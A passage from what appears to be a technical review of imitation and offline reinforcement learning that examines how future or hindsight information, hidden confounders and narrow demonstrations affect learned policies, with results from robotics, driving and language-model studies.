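| Two cubes | 1 | 40 | 57 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 0 | 26 | 41 |
| Giant maze, ant robot | 0 | 73 | 87 |
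| Giant maze, humanoid robot | 0 | 35 | 39 |

The student's sensitivity to the goal also rose, although the penalty applied only to the state. In a test with three cubes, only one of which had to be moved, success rose from 18% to 74%. With a simpler penalty that reduced sensitivity to all parts of the state, success reached only 24%. This suggests that the policy needs to respond to the right object, and that making it less sensitive in general is not enough.

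Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the teacher helped only because it was a smaller network. With identical networks, success with three cubes stayed at 30%, while in the ant maze it fell from 87% to 80%. Part of the gain in the maze may therefore come from the teacher's smaller size.

The remedy was less consistent with RIS, another algorithm that generates its own intermediate goals. It raised success from 21% to 47% in the large humanoid maze, lowered it from 81% to 59% on the one-cube task, and left it at 3% on the three-cube task. It also increased the training time for a million steps from 0.46 to 0.75 hours on the four-cube task and from 0.46 to 1.75 hours in the giant humanoid maze.

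Sobolev bootstrapping helps a network use information that the recordings already contain. If the demonstrator always took the same action in a state, a teacher trained on nearby goals would learn only that action, and its derivatives would provide no evidence about alternatives. The experiments did not vary how diverse the demonstrators' actions were, so they don't show how quickly the benefit disappears as the data become narrower.

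### Action diversity and other differences between datasets

D4RL's datasets differ in several ways, so a difference in scores between two of them does not isolate the effect of action diversity.

Common dataset statistics do not solve this problem. In *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026) trained programs at several skill levels, removed all randomness from their actions, and pooled recordings from two, four or ten of them. Return measures and counts of distinct state–action pairs overlapped too much to reliably identify how a dataset had been made. Yet the mixture affected the results considerably. On hopper, IQL's score fell from 100.7 with two demonstrators to 63.5 with ten, while the score of OptiDICE, another offline algorithm, rose from 45.2 to 89.9. The mixtures also differed in skill, and the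 study did not test return-conditioned policies.

Controlled noise has a similar drawback. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tasks with a known optimal policy and blends its actions with those of a random network, at maximum noise levels of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The experimenter can control the demonstrator precisely, but more noise also makes the demonstrations worse. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* measures coverage and quality separately in its scheduling data and correlates each with performance. This helps separate them, but a correlation across existing datasets is weaker evidence than varying one while holding the other fixed.

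Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to an isolated test in *Geometric Entropy*. They made a simulated robot arm pass through an extra point on its way to an object. The point lay on a circle above the object, and they varied the circle's radius and the number of directions from which the arm approached. A wide circle with one permitted direction gave long but consistent paths, while the same circle with all directions allowed gave diverse ones. The task and the robot's inputs and outputs stayed the same, and each setting had datasets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations.

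Their measure, geometric entropy, measures how much path shapes vary after correcting for the target's position, orientation and distance. It is the logarithm of the effective number of independent shape patterns plus the logarithm of their total variance. Geometric entropy was 3.67 when every direction on a 10-centimetre circle was allowed, 3.00 for a single direction and 2.90 for nearly straight descents. It is related to action diversity but differs from H(A|S) because it compares whole paths instead of choices within the same state.

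When a policy was trained from scratch to stack cubes or insert a peg, success often rose with moderate variety in the demonstrations, then fell as variety increased further. Luo and colleagues explain that a little variety prepares the policy for unfamiliar positions, but too much gives it several incompatible ways to act and no way to choose between them. The best level of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations. For a large pretrained robot model, success declined fairly steadily as variety increased.

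The same test on a real robot arm used 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Cube stacking worked best at a geometric entropy of about 3.3, while success at placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer fell as variety increased. Narrow demonstrations therefore worked better for the easier tasks, at least for a policy that only had to imitate.

The kind of variety matters too. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) separates variation in the paths human operators choose from variation in how fast they move. It treats different paths as useful strategies and different speeds as noise, and reports that removing the speed differences significantly improved performance. A single entropy figure would combine both kinds of variation.

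Neither of these robot studies compares policies trained with and without future information. Adding this information could change the result for varied data, because a later state can show which of several paths the demonstrator was following and so reduce the ambiguity that Luo and colleagues describe. A later state would add little information if the paths were nearly identical.

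## Experiments where the future reveals outside events or hidden knowledge

The simulated robots in most D4RL datasets respond to a given action in nearly the same way every time, and the programs that controlled them acted on the same information that the log contains. On the road, however, lights change, cyclists appear, and drivers notice things that no camera recorded. The later part of a driving log therefore reflects chance events and the driver's private knowledge as well as the effects of the driver's actions. A learner given this information in training can make errors that the D4RL experiments were unlikely to reveal.

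### Traffic lights and inferred latents

Testing self-driving cars in simulation requires simulated traffic that is as varied as real traffic. One approach gives the policy a latent variable that an encoder network infers from what a recorded car did next. At test time, a random draw from the prior replaces the inferred latent. Igl, Shah and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving car company Waymo, explain how this can fail in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2023).

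In their simplest example, a traffic light is red in half the recordings and green in the other half, and the driver always obeys it. The encoder can put "stop" or "go" into the latent, and the policy can then reproduce every recording perfectly by following the latent, without using the light. But the prior has no access to the colour of a future light, so it draws "go" half the time, and the car drives through half of the red lights.

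Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this. For a driver who always stops at red, an exactly conditioned policy would match a clone for every latent that occurred with a red light. A red light never occurred with a "go" latent, so the policy given by Bayes' rule is undefined for that combination, and the network's behaviour depends on what it happened to learn.

A better solution stores only the driver's own choices in the latent. Suppose the driver is inattentive 5% of the time and then does the opposite of what the light requires. A latent that records only whether the driver was paying attention also reproduces every recording perfectly. When the program draws this latent at random, the car goes at 5% of red lights, as the driver did, compared with 50% for the "stop" or "go" latent.

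Both solutions fit the recordings equally well. A penalty on the information in the latent, like the one in PGIF, would favour the better solution in this example, because attention takes 0.29 bits to encode and the action takes 1 bit. The penalty is less reliable on real roads, because information about an outside event can make a recording easier to reproduce, and this gain may outweigh the penalty.

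The prior also matters. Random latents reproduce how often the demonstrator took each action if the program draws each latent as often as it occurred in the current state. Here, the program draws one latent for the whole drive, regardless of what happens later. But PGIF's prior depends on the current state, so it won't necessarily fail when the light is visible.

Igl and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a single decision. Their theorem assumes that the policy reproduces the training data perfectly and relies on the latent as much in testing as in training. It also assumes that the uncertainty about the action that remains once the latent is known is smaller than the information the state gives about the action. Under these assumptions, the policy's actions depend less on the state than the driver's did and are more random within each state. For the driver who is inattentive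 5% of the time, H(A|S) rises from 0.29 bits in the recordings to 1 bit in the policy that follows the "stop" or "go" latent.

This leakage of outside events is a different fault from amplification because it lowers the share of stopping, the usual action at a red light, from 95% to 50%. Narrow demonstrations can still make leakage more likely. The more consistently an expert responds to the light, the more information the state contains about the action, and the easier it is for a latent to meet the theorem's condition.

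Even an ordinary goal can leak information. If the latent is a car's position a few seconds later, the distance from the car's starting point partly reveals how long it waited at the light.

### Robust Type Conditioning

As a remedy, Igl and colleagues propose *Robust Type Conditioning* (RTC), which trains the policy partly on random latents. "Type" is their term for the latent. For part of each training batch, the encoder infers the latent from a recording, and the policy learns to reproduce that recording. For the rest, the latent is a random draw from the prior.

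No recording shows what a driver would have done with a randomly drawn latent, so the second part of the batch needs a different objective. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's driving from recorded driving, and the policy learns to make the two hard to tell apart. Running a red light because of a "go" latent looks unlike the recorded driving, so the policy learns to check the light. The policy's input doesn't indicate whether a latent came from the encoder or the prior, so the policy has to use the parts that describe a driver's own choices and disregard the rest. This training requires a simulator, so RTC is unsuitable for a learner that has only a fixed log.

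Igl and colleagues first tested RTC on a simulated task in which an expert approaches one of two slowly moving goals and chooses the lower one 75% of the time. They compared it with MGAIL, which uses a discriminator but no latent, and with a naive hierarchy, which uses latents but is never trained with random ones. The naive hierarchy closely matched the expert's preference between the goals but was worse at reaching them. RTC did well on both measures and matched the expert's preference much better than MGAIL did.

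Researchers rarely measure how often a policy makes each choice, but they did here. Information about the future helped the policy reproduce the expert's 75/25 split, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2021 warning. But this split is much less extreme than the splits in most expert data.

The larger test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 487,000 nine-second segments of real driving. The policy controlled some of the cars, while the others repeated their recorded movements and so could not react to the policy's mistakes. The table gives averages over 20 training runs. Path error is the average distance from the recorded path in the best of 16 attempts, so a low figure means that at least one attempt came close to what the driver actually did, even if the others did not. The last column shows how much the distribution of distances travelled differs from the distribution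 in the data, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Policy | Segments with a collision | Path error | Mismatch in distance travelled (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 1.2% | – | – |
| MGAIL, no latent | 5.4% | 1.34 m | 3.8 |
| Naive hierarchy | 35.1% | 1.12 m | 2.5 |
| RTC, continuous latent | 4.2% | 1.15 m | 2.2 |
| RTC, discrete latent | 4.2% | 1.12 m | 2.6 |

The naive hierarchy produced varied and realistic paths but collided about eight times as often as RTC. Igl and colleagues attribute the collisions to latents that encoded when to brake or start moving, but they did not measure what the latents contained. Practice with random latents could also have fixed other problems, such as latents from the prior that were unlike any the encoder produced. Still, we would expect good paths and frequent collisions if the policy had learned where drivers go and taken its timing from the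 latent.

Engineers can also prevent leakage by restricting what the latent can encode. Symphony, an earlier method, uses the sequence of lane segments that a car later drove along, which reveals the route but not the timing. It collided in 6.4% of segments. It matched the distances travelled less closely than MGAIL did, because lane segments can't represent a driver's style.

### Knowledge missing from the log

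*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives the example of a driver who goes because of eye contact with another driver. The log records that the driver went and that nothing happened, but not why it was safe, so the eye contact is a hidden confounder.

Missing information isn't always a confounder. If the demonstrator couldn't see a patch of ice either, the log correctly records how often cars skid when nobody knows about the ice. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes privileged information, which the expert can observe, from confounding noise, which contaminates the demonstrations without the expert's knowledge. The rest of this section mostly concerns privileged information.

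Linial and colleagues give an example in which a hidden confounder reverses the ranking of two actions. Suppose two-thirds of days are easy and the rest are hard. Action A succeeds on 1/2 of easy days and 1/4 of hard days, while action B succeeds on 1/3 and 1/6, so A is better on both. The demonstrator can tell the days apart and uses B on easy days and A on hard ones. In the log, B succeeds 33% of the time and A 25%. A learner that doesn't know which days were easy will choose B, however much data it has.

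B is also the more common action here, so a return-conditioned policy amplifies the bias. Conditioning on success raises B's share from 67% to 73%. The true success rates over all days are 28% for B and 42% for A, which would instead lower B's share to 57%.

According to Linial and colleagues, D4RL's walking and running datasets contain no hidden confounding by construction. They create benchmarks with hidden confounding by removing a variable from the recorded observations or adding noise to them after the demonstrator has acted. Six of the seven datasets in the offline PGIF experiments were unmodified D4RL walking and running datasets. Those experiments therefore could not have shown whether future information amplifies bias from the demonstrator's private knowledge of the environment.

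### The windy corridor

Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) tested this problem directly in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They started from contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a critic network to distinguish states that followed an action in the same recording from states in unrelated recordings. The critic's score estimates how likely the action is to lead to the goal. The method therefore learns values from recorded futures, as goal relabelling does.

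Their main example is a grid with two routes to a goal. The short route takes about 13 steps and passes beside lava, while the safe route takes about 39. At each step, wind has a 10% chance of blowing from each of four directions, and otherwise the air is still. At six points on the short route, moving forward in one of these winds ends in the lava. The demonstrator can see the wind and waits at those points when necessary, but the learner can neither see the wind nor wait.

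The log contains 952 trips along the short route and 48 along the safe one, and all of them reached the goal, so going forward beside the lava appears to carry no risk. A learner that goes forward regardless of the wind has a 10% chance of failure each time. If it had to pass all six points once, it would survive about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

#### A case of amplification

A simpler version shows how this changes a return-conditioned policy. Suppose a good wind blows half the time, and going forward succeeds only in a good wind. The expert waits for a good wind, so every recorded move forward succeeds, but a learner that can't see the wind would succeed only 50% of the time by going forward. A safe route succeeds 80% of the time for anyone.

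If 90 of 100 recordings use the short route and 10 use the safe one, the log contains 90 successes on the short route and 8 on the safe route. Conditioning on success raises the short route's share from 90% to 90/98, or 91.8%. With the learner's true success rates, there would be 45 successes on the short route and 8 on the safe route, and the short route's share would fall to 84.9%. Conditioning should therefore have made the policy take the short route less often, but the expert's hidden knowledge made the policy take it more often.

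Conditioning lowers performance only slightly in this case. A clone of the expert would succeed 53.0% of the time and the conditioned policy 52.4%, compared with 80% for a policy that always takes the safe route. Most of the loss comes from the expert's habit, which the clone also copies. A learner that picks the action with the higher recorded success rate would do worse than either, because it would always go forward and succeed half the time.

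More varied data would not remove this error. With a 50/50 split, the share of going forward after conditioning on success is 55.6%, but the true rates would make it 38.5%. The gap is 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the 90/10 split and less than 1 for a 99/1 split. The hidden confounder distorts the odds by the same factor each time, but this changes the shares most when neither action dominates. Narrow data therefore do not cause this kind of amplification, which is small when the log is very narrow.

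#### Pessimistic counterfactuals

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called *Causal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (CauCRL). It uses a model that predicts what would have happened if the agent had taken a given action in the demonstrator's situation. The recordings show the outcome only when that action matches the demonstrator's. For other actions, CauCRL trains the model to predict bad outcomes, which it takes from separate recordings of unskilled behaviour. A smoothness constraint keeps the model from predicting a bad outcome for an action that barely differs from the demonstrator's.

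The program then generates imaginary trajectories. At each step, it samples an action the demonstrator might have taken, combines it with the learner's own action, and uses the model to produce the next state. The critic learns from these trajectories instead of the recorded ones.

In the simplified corridor, the expert waits half the time. The pessimistic model keeps the recorded successes from the cases where the expert went forward, and counts going forward as a failure in the cases where the expert waited. It therefore estimates that going forward succeeds 50% of the time, which is correct because the expert waited only when going forward would have failed. If the expert had also waited for unrelated reasons, the estimate would be too low.

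The same assumption could unfairly penalise rare actions. The expert took the safe route in only 10% of recordings, so if we assume it would have failed in all the others, the safe route's worst-case success rate is 8%. CauCRL avoids this in the windy corridor because Huang and colleagues built some knowledge of the task into the model. The model treats the results of turning as certain and allows a forward move to end only in a nearby square.

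They also tested CauCRL in two simulated mazes. In PointMaze, the short route crosses three patches of swamp, and each patch traps the agent if the patch is active when the agent crosses it. In AntMaze, rocks can fall on the short route. The demonstrator can see these dangers in advance. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

| Task | Demonstrator's trips on the safe route | Standard contrastive learning | CauCRL |
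|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 5% | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| PointMaze | 5% | 34.7% | 100% |
| AntMaze | 50% | 62.9% | 81.5% |

In the corridor, CauCRL took the safe route in every test, even though that route was rare in the data. Standard contrastive learning settled on the short route in every training run. In PointMaze, standard contrastive learning also never took the safe route, and its success rate almost exactly matched the 34.3% chance that all three patches are inactive when the agent crosses them.

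On those two tasks, the short route's share rose from about 95% in the demonstrations to 100% in the learned policy. We can't attribute the whole rise to hidden knowledge, because Huang and colleagues tested every policy without randomness, and a clone that always takes its most likely action would also choose the short route every time. Their goal-conditioned clone did this in PointMaze. The AntMaze result is more informative about narrowness, because standard contrastive learning did considerably worse than CauCRL even though the demonstrator had used the two routes equally often.

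CauCRL also had data that the other methods lacked. In the corridor, its model learned from 1,000 extra trajectories of a random policy. In AntMaze, Huang and colleagues made the demonstrator cross when it would have waited, and added 300 of the resulting collisions to the model's training data. Part of the improvement on these tasks could come from this data. The PointMaze comparison is fairer because every method used the same log, which included 1,451 failures. None of the tasks had a control condition in which the demonstrator ignored the danger, so the experiments don't show how much of the other methods' loss was due to hidden knowledge.

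### Self-delusion in sequence models

Hidden knowledge can also mislead a policy after training, when the policy uses its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem, building on 2010 work by Ortega and Braun. It affects sequence models such as Decision Transformer and language models, which predict the next item from everything before it, including their own past actions.

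Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not told where the prize was, learns that each box is opened half the time and that opening a box is always followed by a prize. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. The prediction is wrong because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

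The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a) in causal theory. An intervention is a change made from outside, so it gives no evidence about the action's usual causes. The probability that the chosen box contains the prize therefore remains 50%. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, because the results of an action count as evidence.

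Self-delusion can also occur in a longer task. Ortega and colleagues consider a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts by giving each lever a 20% probability of being the best. If it pulls one and gets nothing, that lever's probability should fall to 7.7%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33%. In their sample runs, imitators that made this mistake tended to repeat their earlier actions and often settled on the wrong lever.

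A more consistent expert makes the delusion stronger. If the expert pulled the best lever 95% of the time and divided the remaining pulls equally, the mistaken belief after a failed pull would be 86%. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) make the same point more generally, expecting large delusions when the expert's actions reveal much more about the hidden fact than the environment's responses do, for example when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy.

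H(A|S) would not reveal this risk. The best lever differs between recordings, so the expert's first action is spread evenly over the five levers and has an entropy of 2.32 bits, no matter how consistently the expert acts once it knows the best lever. A log can therefore appear to have high action diversity when most of the variation is a response to something the learner can't see.

Ortega and colleagues also warn against conditioning on a goal or return when the outcome depends on a hidden fact. In the recordings, a good outcome is evidence about that fact. In the windy corridor, for example, success is evidence that the wind was favourable, so a model asked for success chooses actions as if the wind were favourable, even though the request has no effect on the wind.

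They regard self-delusion as unrelated to ordinary confounding in observational data. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, instead describe it as a problem that earlier work on confounded imitation had identified. The two problems share a cause but appear at different times. In the windy corridor, the recorded success rates are wrong for the learner before it takes a step, whereas self-delusion arises only after the model has acted and treats its own action as evidence.

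### Remedies for confounded imitation

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what the right action would have been. This requires the expert to be available during training, and they leave open how to train such a policy from a fixed log. If the expert opened the second box in a recording and the learner opens the first, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A different recording that begins with the first box doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that time.

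Later researchers replaced the expert with practice in the environment. Vuorio and colleagues first have the imitator explore without access to the hidden fact, and train a network to infer that fact from how the environment responds. The exploratory actions don't depend on the hidden fact, so the network can't learn to use them as evidence. They then apply this network to the expert's recordings and train the policy to imitate the expert given the inferred fact.

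The researchers tested the method on a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with an unknown target speed, and a four-legged robot with an uncertain goal. Ordinary clones with memory performed much worse than clones that knew the hidden fact. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain the gap, because the researchers generated new expert data throughout training. The new method performed as well as training with a live expert on two of the tasks and came close on the third.

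Vuorio and colleagues changed the original design after finding it better to train the policy on what the network could infer at the current step than on what it could infer from the whole trajectory, which includes future steps. This matches the information used in training to the information available at test time.

Douglas and colleagues studied a simpler remedy, training the model further on its own attempts. Their model first learned to open a 15-switch padlock from recordings of experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. Because the experts always succeeded, the model learned to expect success after flipping the last switches, even when it had guessed their settings. Further training on its own games reduced a measure of this error from 1.386 to 0.177. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because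 training could not reveal the settings of the five varying switches.

Retraining can improve a policy's choices when one option is better without the hidden knowledge. In the simplified corridor, conditioning on the expert's data first raises the share of trips that go forward to 91.8%. If the policy then repeatedly collects its own trips and learns from the successful ones, each round multiplies the odds of going forward by 0.5/0.8. The safe route becomes the more common choice in the sixth round. This would happen in the fifth round if training started from a clone, so the expert's misleading success rate delays the change by about one round.

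A demonstrator's poor later choices can make a good first move look bad. The same thing happens when a log mixes demonstrators of different skill, where the hidden fact is who is acting. Douglas and colleagues call this problem *predictor-policy incoherence*, and D4RL's medium-expert data could cause it in a learner that conditions on the future. They tested a remedy by training a return-conditioned model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then retraining it twice on games it had played itself. Its average score when moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

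A remedy that uses only recordings needs extra assumptions. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) uses instrumental variables, which supply variation unrelated to the confounder. It extends earlier methods of this kind to hidden influences that persist over more than two actions.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) assume that the engineer knows which variables influence which others. In one task, a robot walks through a maze in an unrecorded wind. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass readings help predict the expert's actions in the recordings, but this relationship changes when the wind does. Their method uses the known causal structure to identify the compass as unsafe and removes it from the policy's inputs.

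With a new wind pattern, an ordinary clone never reached the goal in the medium-sized maze, while a clone without the compass reached it 78% of the time and the expert 88%. Tagor and colleagues also adapted two algorithms that practise in the environment. One succeeded 91% of the time in the same maze, and the other succeeded 59% of the time in the large maze, where the expert's success rate was 56%.

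None of these policies used information about the future, so hidden causes can mislead an ordinary clone as well. The fault is also hard to detect. Tagor and colleagues compared training results for three algorithms, and under the original wind, the versions with and without the compass performed about equally well. In some cases the compass improved the score. An engineer who tested the policy only under that wind would have had no reason to remove the compass.

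## Experiments with teachers that see the future

A student trained by a hindsight teacher never receives information about the future, so unlike a return-conditioned policy, it needs no substitute for that information when it acts. The student can still learn errors from the teacher, which may favour actions or a style of reasoning that make sense only to someone who knows what happened next.

### What a student learns from its teacher

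Many recent methods use *self-distillation*, in which the teacher and student are copies of the same network, but only the teacher receives the extra information, such as a worked solution or the rest of a recording. In the *on-policy* version, the student attempts the task itself. At each step, both copies assign probabilities to the possible next actions, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

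The student can't tell which future the teacher saw, so it has to learn one compromise between the teacher's answers. Suppose the driver goes 80% of the time and waits 20%, and a later video frame identifies the choice correctly 90% of the time. The frame suggests going in 74% of the recordings, and an exact teacher then gives going a probability of 97%. In the other 26%, the frame suggests waiting, and the teacher gives going a probability of 31%.

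The compromise depends on how training measures the gap between teacher and student, and both the forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences are in use. The forward divergence mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to actions that are likely under the teacher. The student minimises it by matching the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities, which is 80%, and so reproduces the driver's habit. The reverse divergence mainly penalises the student for giving probability to actions that are unlikely under the teacher. The student minimises it by matching the result of averaging the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities and rescaling, which is 92%. Going is no better than waiting in this example, so the increase is amplification.

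The result also depends on which futures the teacher sees. If it sees only successful recordings, the ordinary average is the policy conditioned on success, including any error from a hidden confounder.

### Future video in robot training

Giving the teacher future information is well justified when a log mixes several good ways of doing a task, because the current camera image alone doesn't show which one the demonstrator had begun. HINT-WAM, by Phuong and colleagues, relies on later video frames to show the teacher which one it was.

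They tested the method on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 3,921 human demonstrations, and ran each trained policy 50 times per task.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning, 5,000 steps | 78.9% |
| Cloning, 3,000 steps, then a second run of 2,000 | 71.6% |
| Teacher with the video of a different episode | 80.3% |
| Teacher with the correct video, student learns the average movement | 79.0% |
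| Teacher with the correct video, student learns the full distribution | 85.2% |

Success was 4.9 points lower with the wrong video than with the correct one. The PGIF experiments lacked this kind of control. However, Phuong and colleagues used a single random seed, and the two cloning runs differ by more than seven points despite very similar training. The statistical tests compare tasks, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain with a new seed.

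Seeing the future video reduced the teacher's error in predicting recorded actions by only 3.3% on held-out data. This fits the earlier point that the future adds little information about an action that the present already largely determines. Success rose by 32 points on the 13 tasks that the clone completed less than half the time, but fell by 1.7 points on the 42 tasks that the clone had nearly mastered. Phuong and colleagues caution that part of this pattern may be regression to the mean.

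The method that matches the full distribution could itself narrow behaviour. It draws four actions from the student and one from the teacher, pulls the student's actions towards the teacher's, and pushes the student's actions apart so that they don't all settle on the average. Phuong and colleagues note that with four samples the push is slightly too weak. In an ideal case with two possible actions, the weaker push would turn an 80/20 teacher into a 90/10 student, and the student would always take an action that the teacher takes at least 87.5% of the time. The method also includes a cloning term, which would counteract this. Their two-action test would not have revealed the problem, because both actions were equally common and the weaker push leaves an even split unchanged.

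Phuong and colleagues neither measured nor varied the diversity of the demonstrations, so their results bear on the 2021 warning only indirectly.

### Relabelled robot attempts

Researchers can also use hindsight to change the instruction attached to an attempt. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start with a robot policy that follows written instructions but usually fails at a new task. They improve it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the policy attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are identical and the policy learns nothing from them.

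The method sends the video of a failed attempt to a vision-language model, which describes what the robot actually did or answers that it did nothing of interest. The description becomes a new instruction, and the model judges every attempt in the group against it. If the robot put the tape in the bowl when asked for the green container, the attempt becomes a successful example of putting the tape in the bowl. The vision-language model labels attempts after seeing their outcomes, and the policy learns from those labels instead of matching the model's actions.

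When told to close a microwave in simulation, the starting policy never succeeded and often handled a mug instead. After training with relabelled attempts, it succeeded 94% of the time and no longer went for the mug. Xu and colleagues then shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts but left the movements and scores unchanged. Success fell to 0%, so the benefit came from matching each behaviour with the right description. This is good evidence that hindsight can separate behaviours that a policy has confused.

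A policy controlling a real robot arm had a similar habit. After training on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks, it often grasped the tape whatever the instruction. Within 160 attempts at putting the green container in the bowl, hindsight relabelling raised success from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO alone. Here, relabelling weakened the inherited habit by teaching the policy to associate grasping the tape with instructions about the tape.

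Reinforcement learning seems to be important to the result. When Xu and colleagues adapted an older method that imitates relabelled attempts, it reached 1.5% success on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

They added noise to the robot's actions to vary the diversity of its attempts, but they did not vary the diversity of the original demonstrations. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and relabelling benefited from it more than GRPO did. They acknowledge that a policy with repetitive behaviour leaves little to relabel. A robot that always grasps the tape can produce many examples about tape but none about the green container, so very narrow demonstrations would limit the method even if relabelling did not amplify their bias.

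### Robot policies conditioned on estimated advantage

Other robot policies use hindsight to label each action as better or worse than usual. The best-known method is RECAP, from *π\*0.6* (2025). As *ExToken* (2026) describes it, RECAP trains a value function on completed trajectories to estimate each action's advantage, then trains the policy to predict recorded actions both with and without a high-advantage label. The data include demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, even poor ones. When the robot acts, the policy receives the high-advantage label. *Value as Memory* (2026) uses a similar label, which is 1 if the estimated advantage exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

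In principle, conditioning on advantage can overcome a demonstrator's habit much faster than conditioning on success. In the earlier 95/5 example, where the rare action succeeds 90% of the time and the common one 60%, conditioning on success raised the rare action's share only to 7.3%. The state's average success rate is 61.5%, so the rare action has an advantage of +28.5 percentage points and the common one −1.5. With exact estimates and a threshold of zero, only the rare action is labeled high-advantage, so a policy conditioned on that label always takes it.

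Narrow data make this result fragile. The common action largely determines the state's average, so its advantage is always close to zero, and a small error can change its label. If errors give the common action the high-advantage label half the time, the rare action's share is only 9.5%. If the demonstrator always takes the same action, the data contain no other action to compare it with.

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) reports that simple advantage-conditioned policies typically do worse than dedicated reinforcement learning. It addresses this partly by training on "imagined" actions, which are drawn from the unconditioned policy and labelled with estimated advantages, so the learner sees a wider range of actions in each state. Another option is stronger guidance at test time, but *π\*0.6* warns that this can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the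 robot's behaviour aggressive, so RECAP adjusts the threshold instead.

*AWLS* (2026) provides evidence that estimated advantages can separate good demonstrations from bad ones. The experiment added noise to an expert's actions until its success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%, then mixed the noisy recordings with clean ones in different proportions. A cloned policy produced movements resembling both the noisy and clean recordings, while the advantage-weighted policy stayed close to the clean ones. Every method got worse as the noisy share grew, but the advantage-weighted policy succeeded more often than the cloning and value-maximising methods.

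The noise changed both the quality and the diversity of the demonstrations, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares RECAP's advantage-conditioned component with another method, but this comparison has a similar limitation. RECAP's data came mostly from ordinary attempts, while the other method's data came from slips and displacements that the researchers caused on purpose. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about the 2021 warning.

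### Hindsight in language models

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight to train a language model's predictions instead of its actions. Before a task, the model writes what might go wrong. After the attempt, a copy of the model, acting as teacher, reads the full record, the correct answer and a note on any error, then assigns probabilities to each piece of the prediction. The model learns to match these probabilities. It doesn't have to write predictions when it is used, but the training changes the same network that chooses its actions.

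The method helped most when ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from. On programming tasks, a small model's attempts all got the same score in 98% of the groups, almost always because they all failed. The model finished training with a success rate of 0% using reinforcement learning alone and 60.6% with the new method added.

Ordinary self-distillation, which trains the actions directly, was less reliable. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching several documents, it lowered the larger model's score from 67.9% to 62.4%. Adding the new method raised the score to 78.6%, but this comparison also changed the information the ordinary teacher received, so the extra training on predictions may not explain the whole gain. On simulated household tasks, each of the eight versions tested improved some kinds of task and made others worse.

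Much as Venuto and colleagues did in 2021, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model learning from its own hindsight can reinforce errors and biases from its original training, its data or its feedback. They did not test this risk or vary the diversity of the demonstrations, so the gains don't show whether those errors and biases became stronger.

It is also unclear how much the extra information contributes to such gains. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) compared mathematics teachers that saw a worked solution with teachers that saw only the problem. On hard problems, the solution raised a medium-sized teacher's own accuracy from 1% to 64%. But even with the solution, teachers of three sizes flagged only 13% to 26% of the faulty passages in a student's reasoning.

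The models have a thinking mode that researchers can switch on or off. The students gained most when this mode was on for the teacher while it scored their attempts, and off for the students in both training and testing. With this combination, students of problem-only teachers did better on average at all three model sizes, by 1, 15 and 9 percentage points, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the gains depended on the teacher's thinking mode rather than the solution. In the HINT-WAM comparison, by contrast, the correct video helped more than an unrelated one. Qiu and Agarwal did not vary the diversity of the worked solutions, but their result shows why a test of the warning needs a matching teacher without the extra information. Otherwise, researchers could wrongly attribute a change in behaviour to hindsight.

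### Expressed uncertainty

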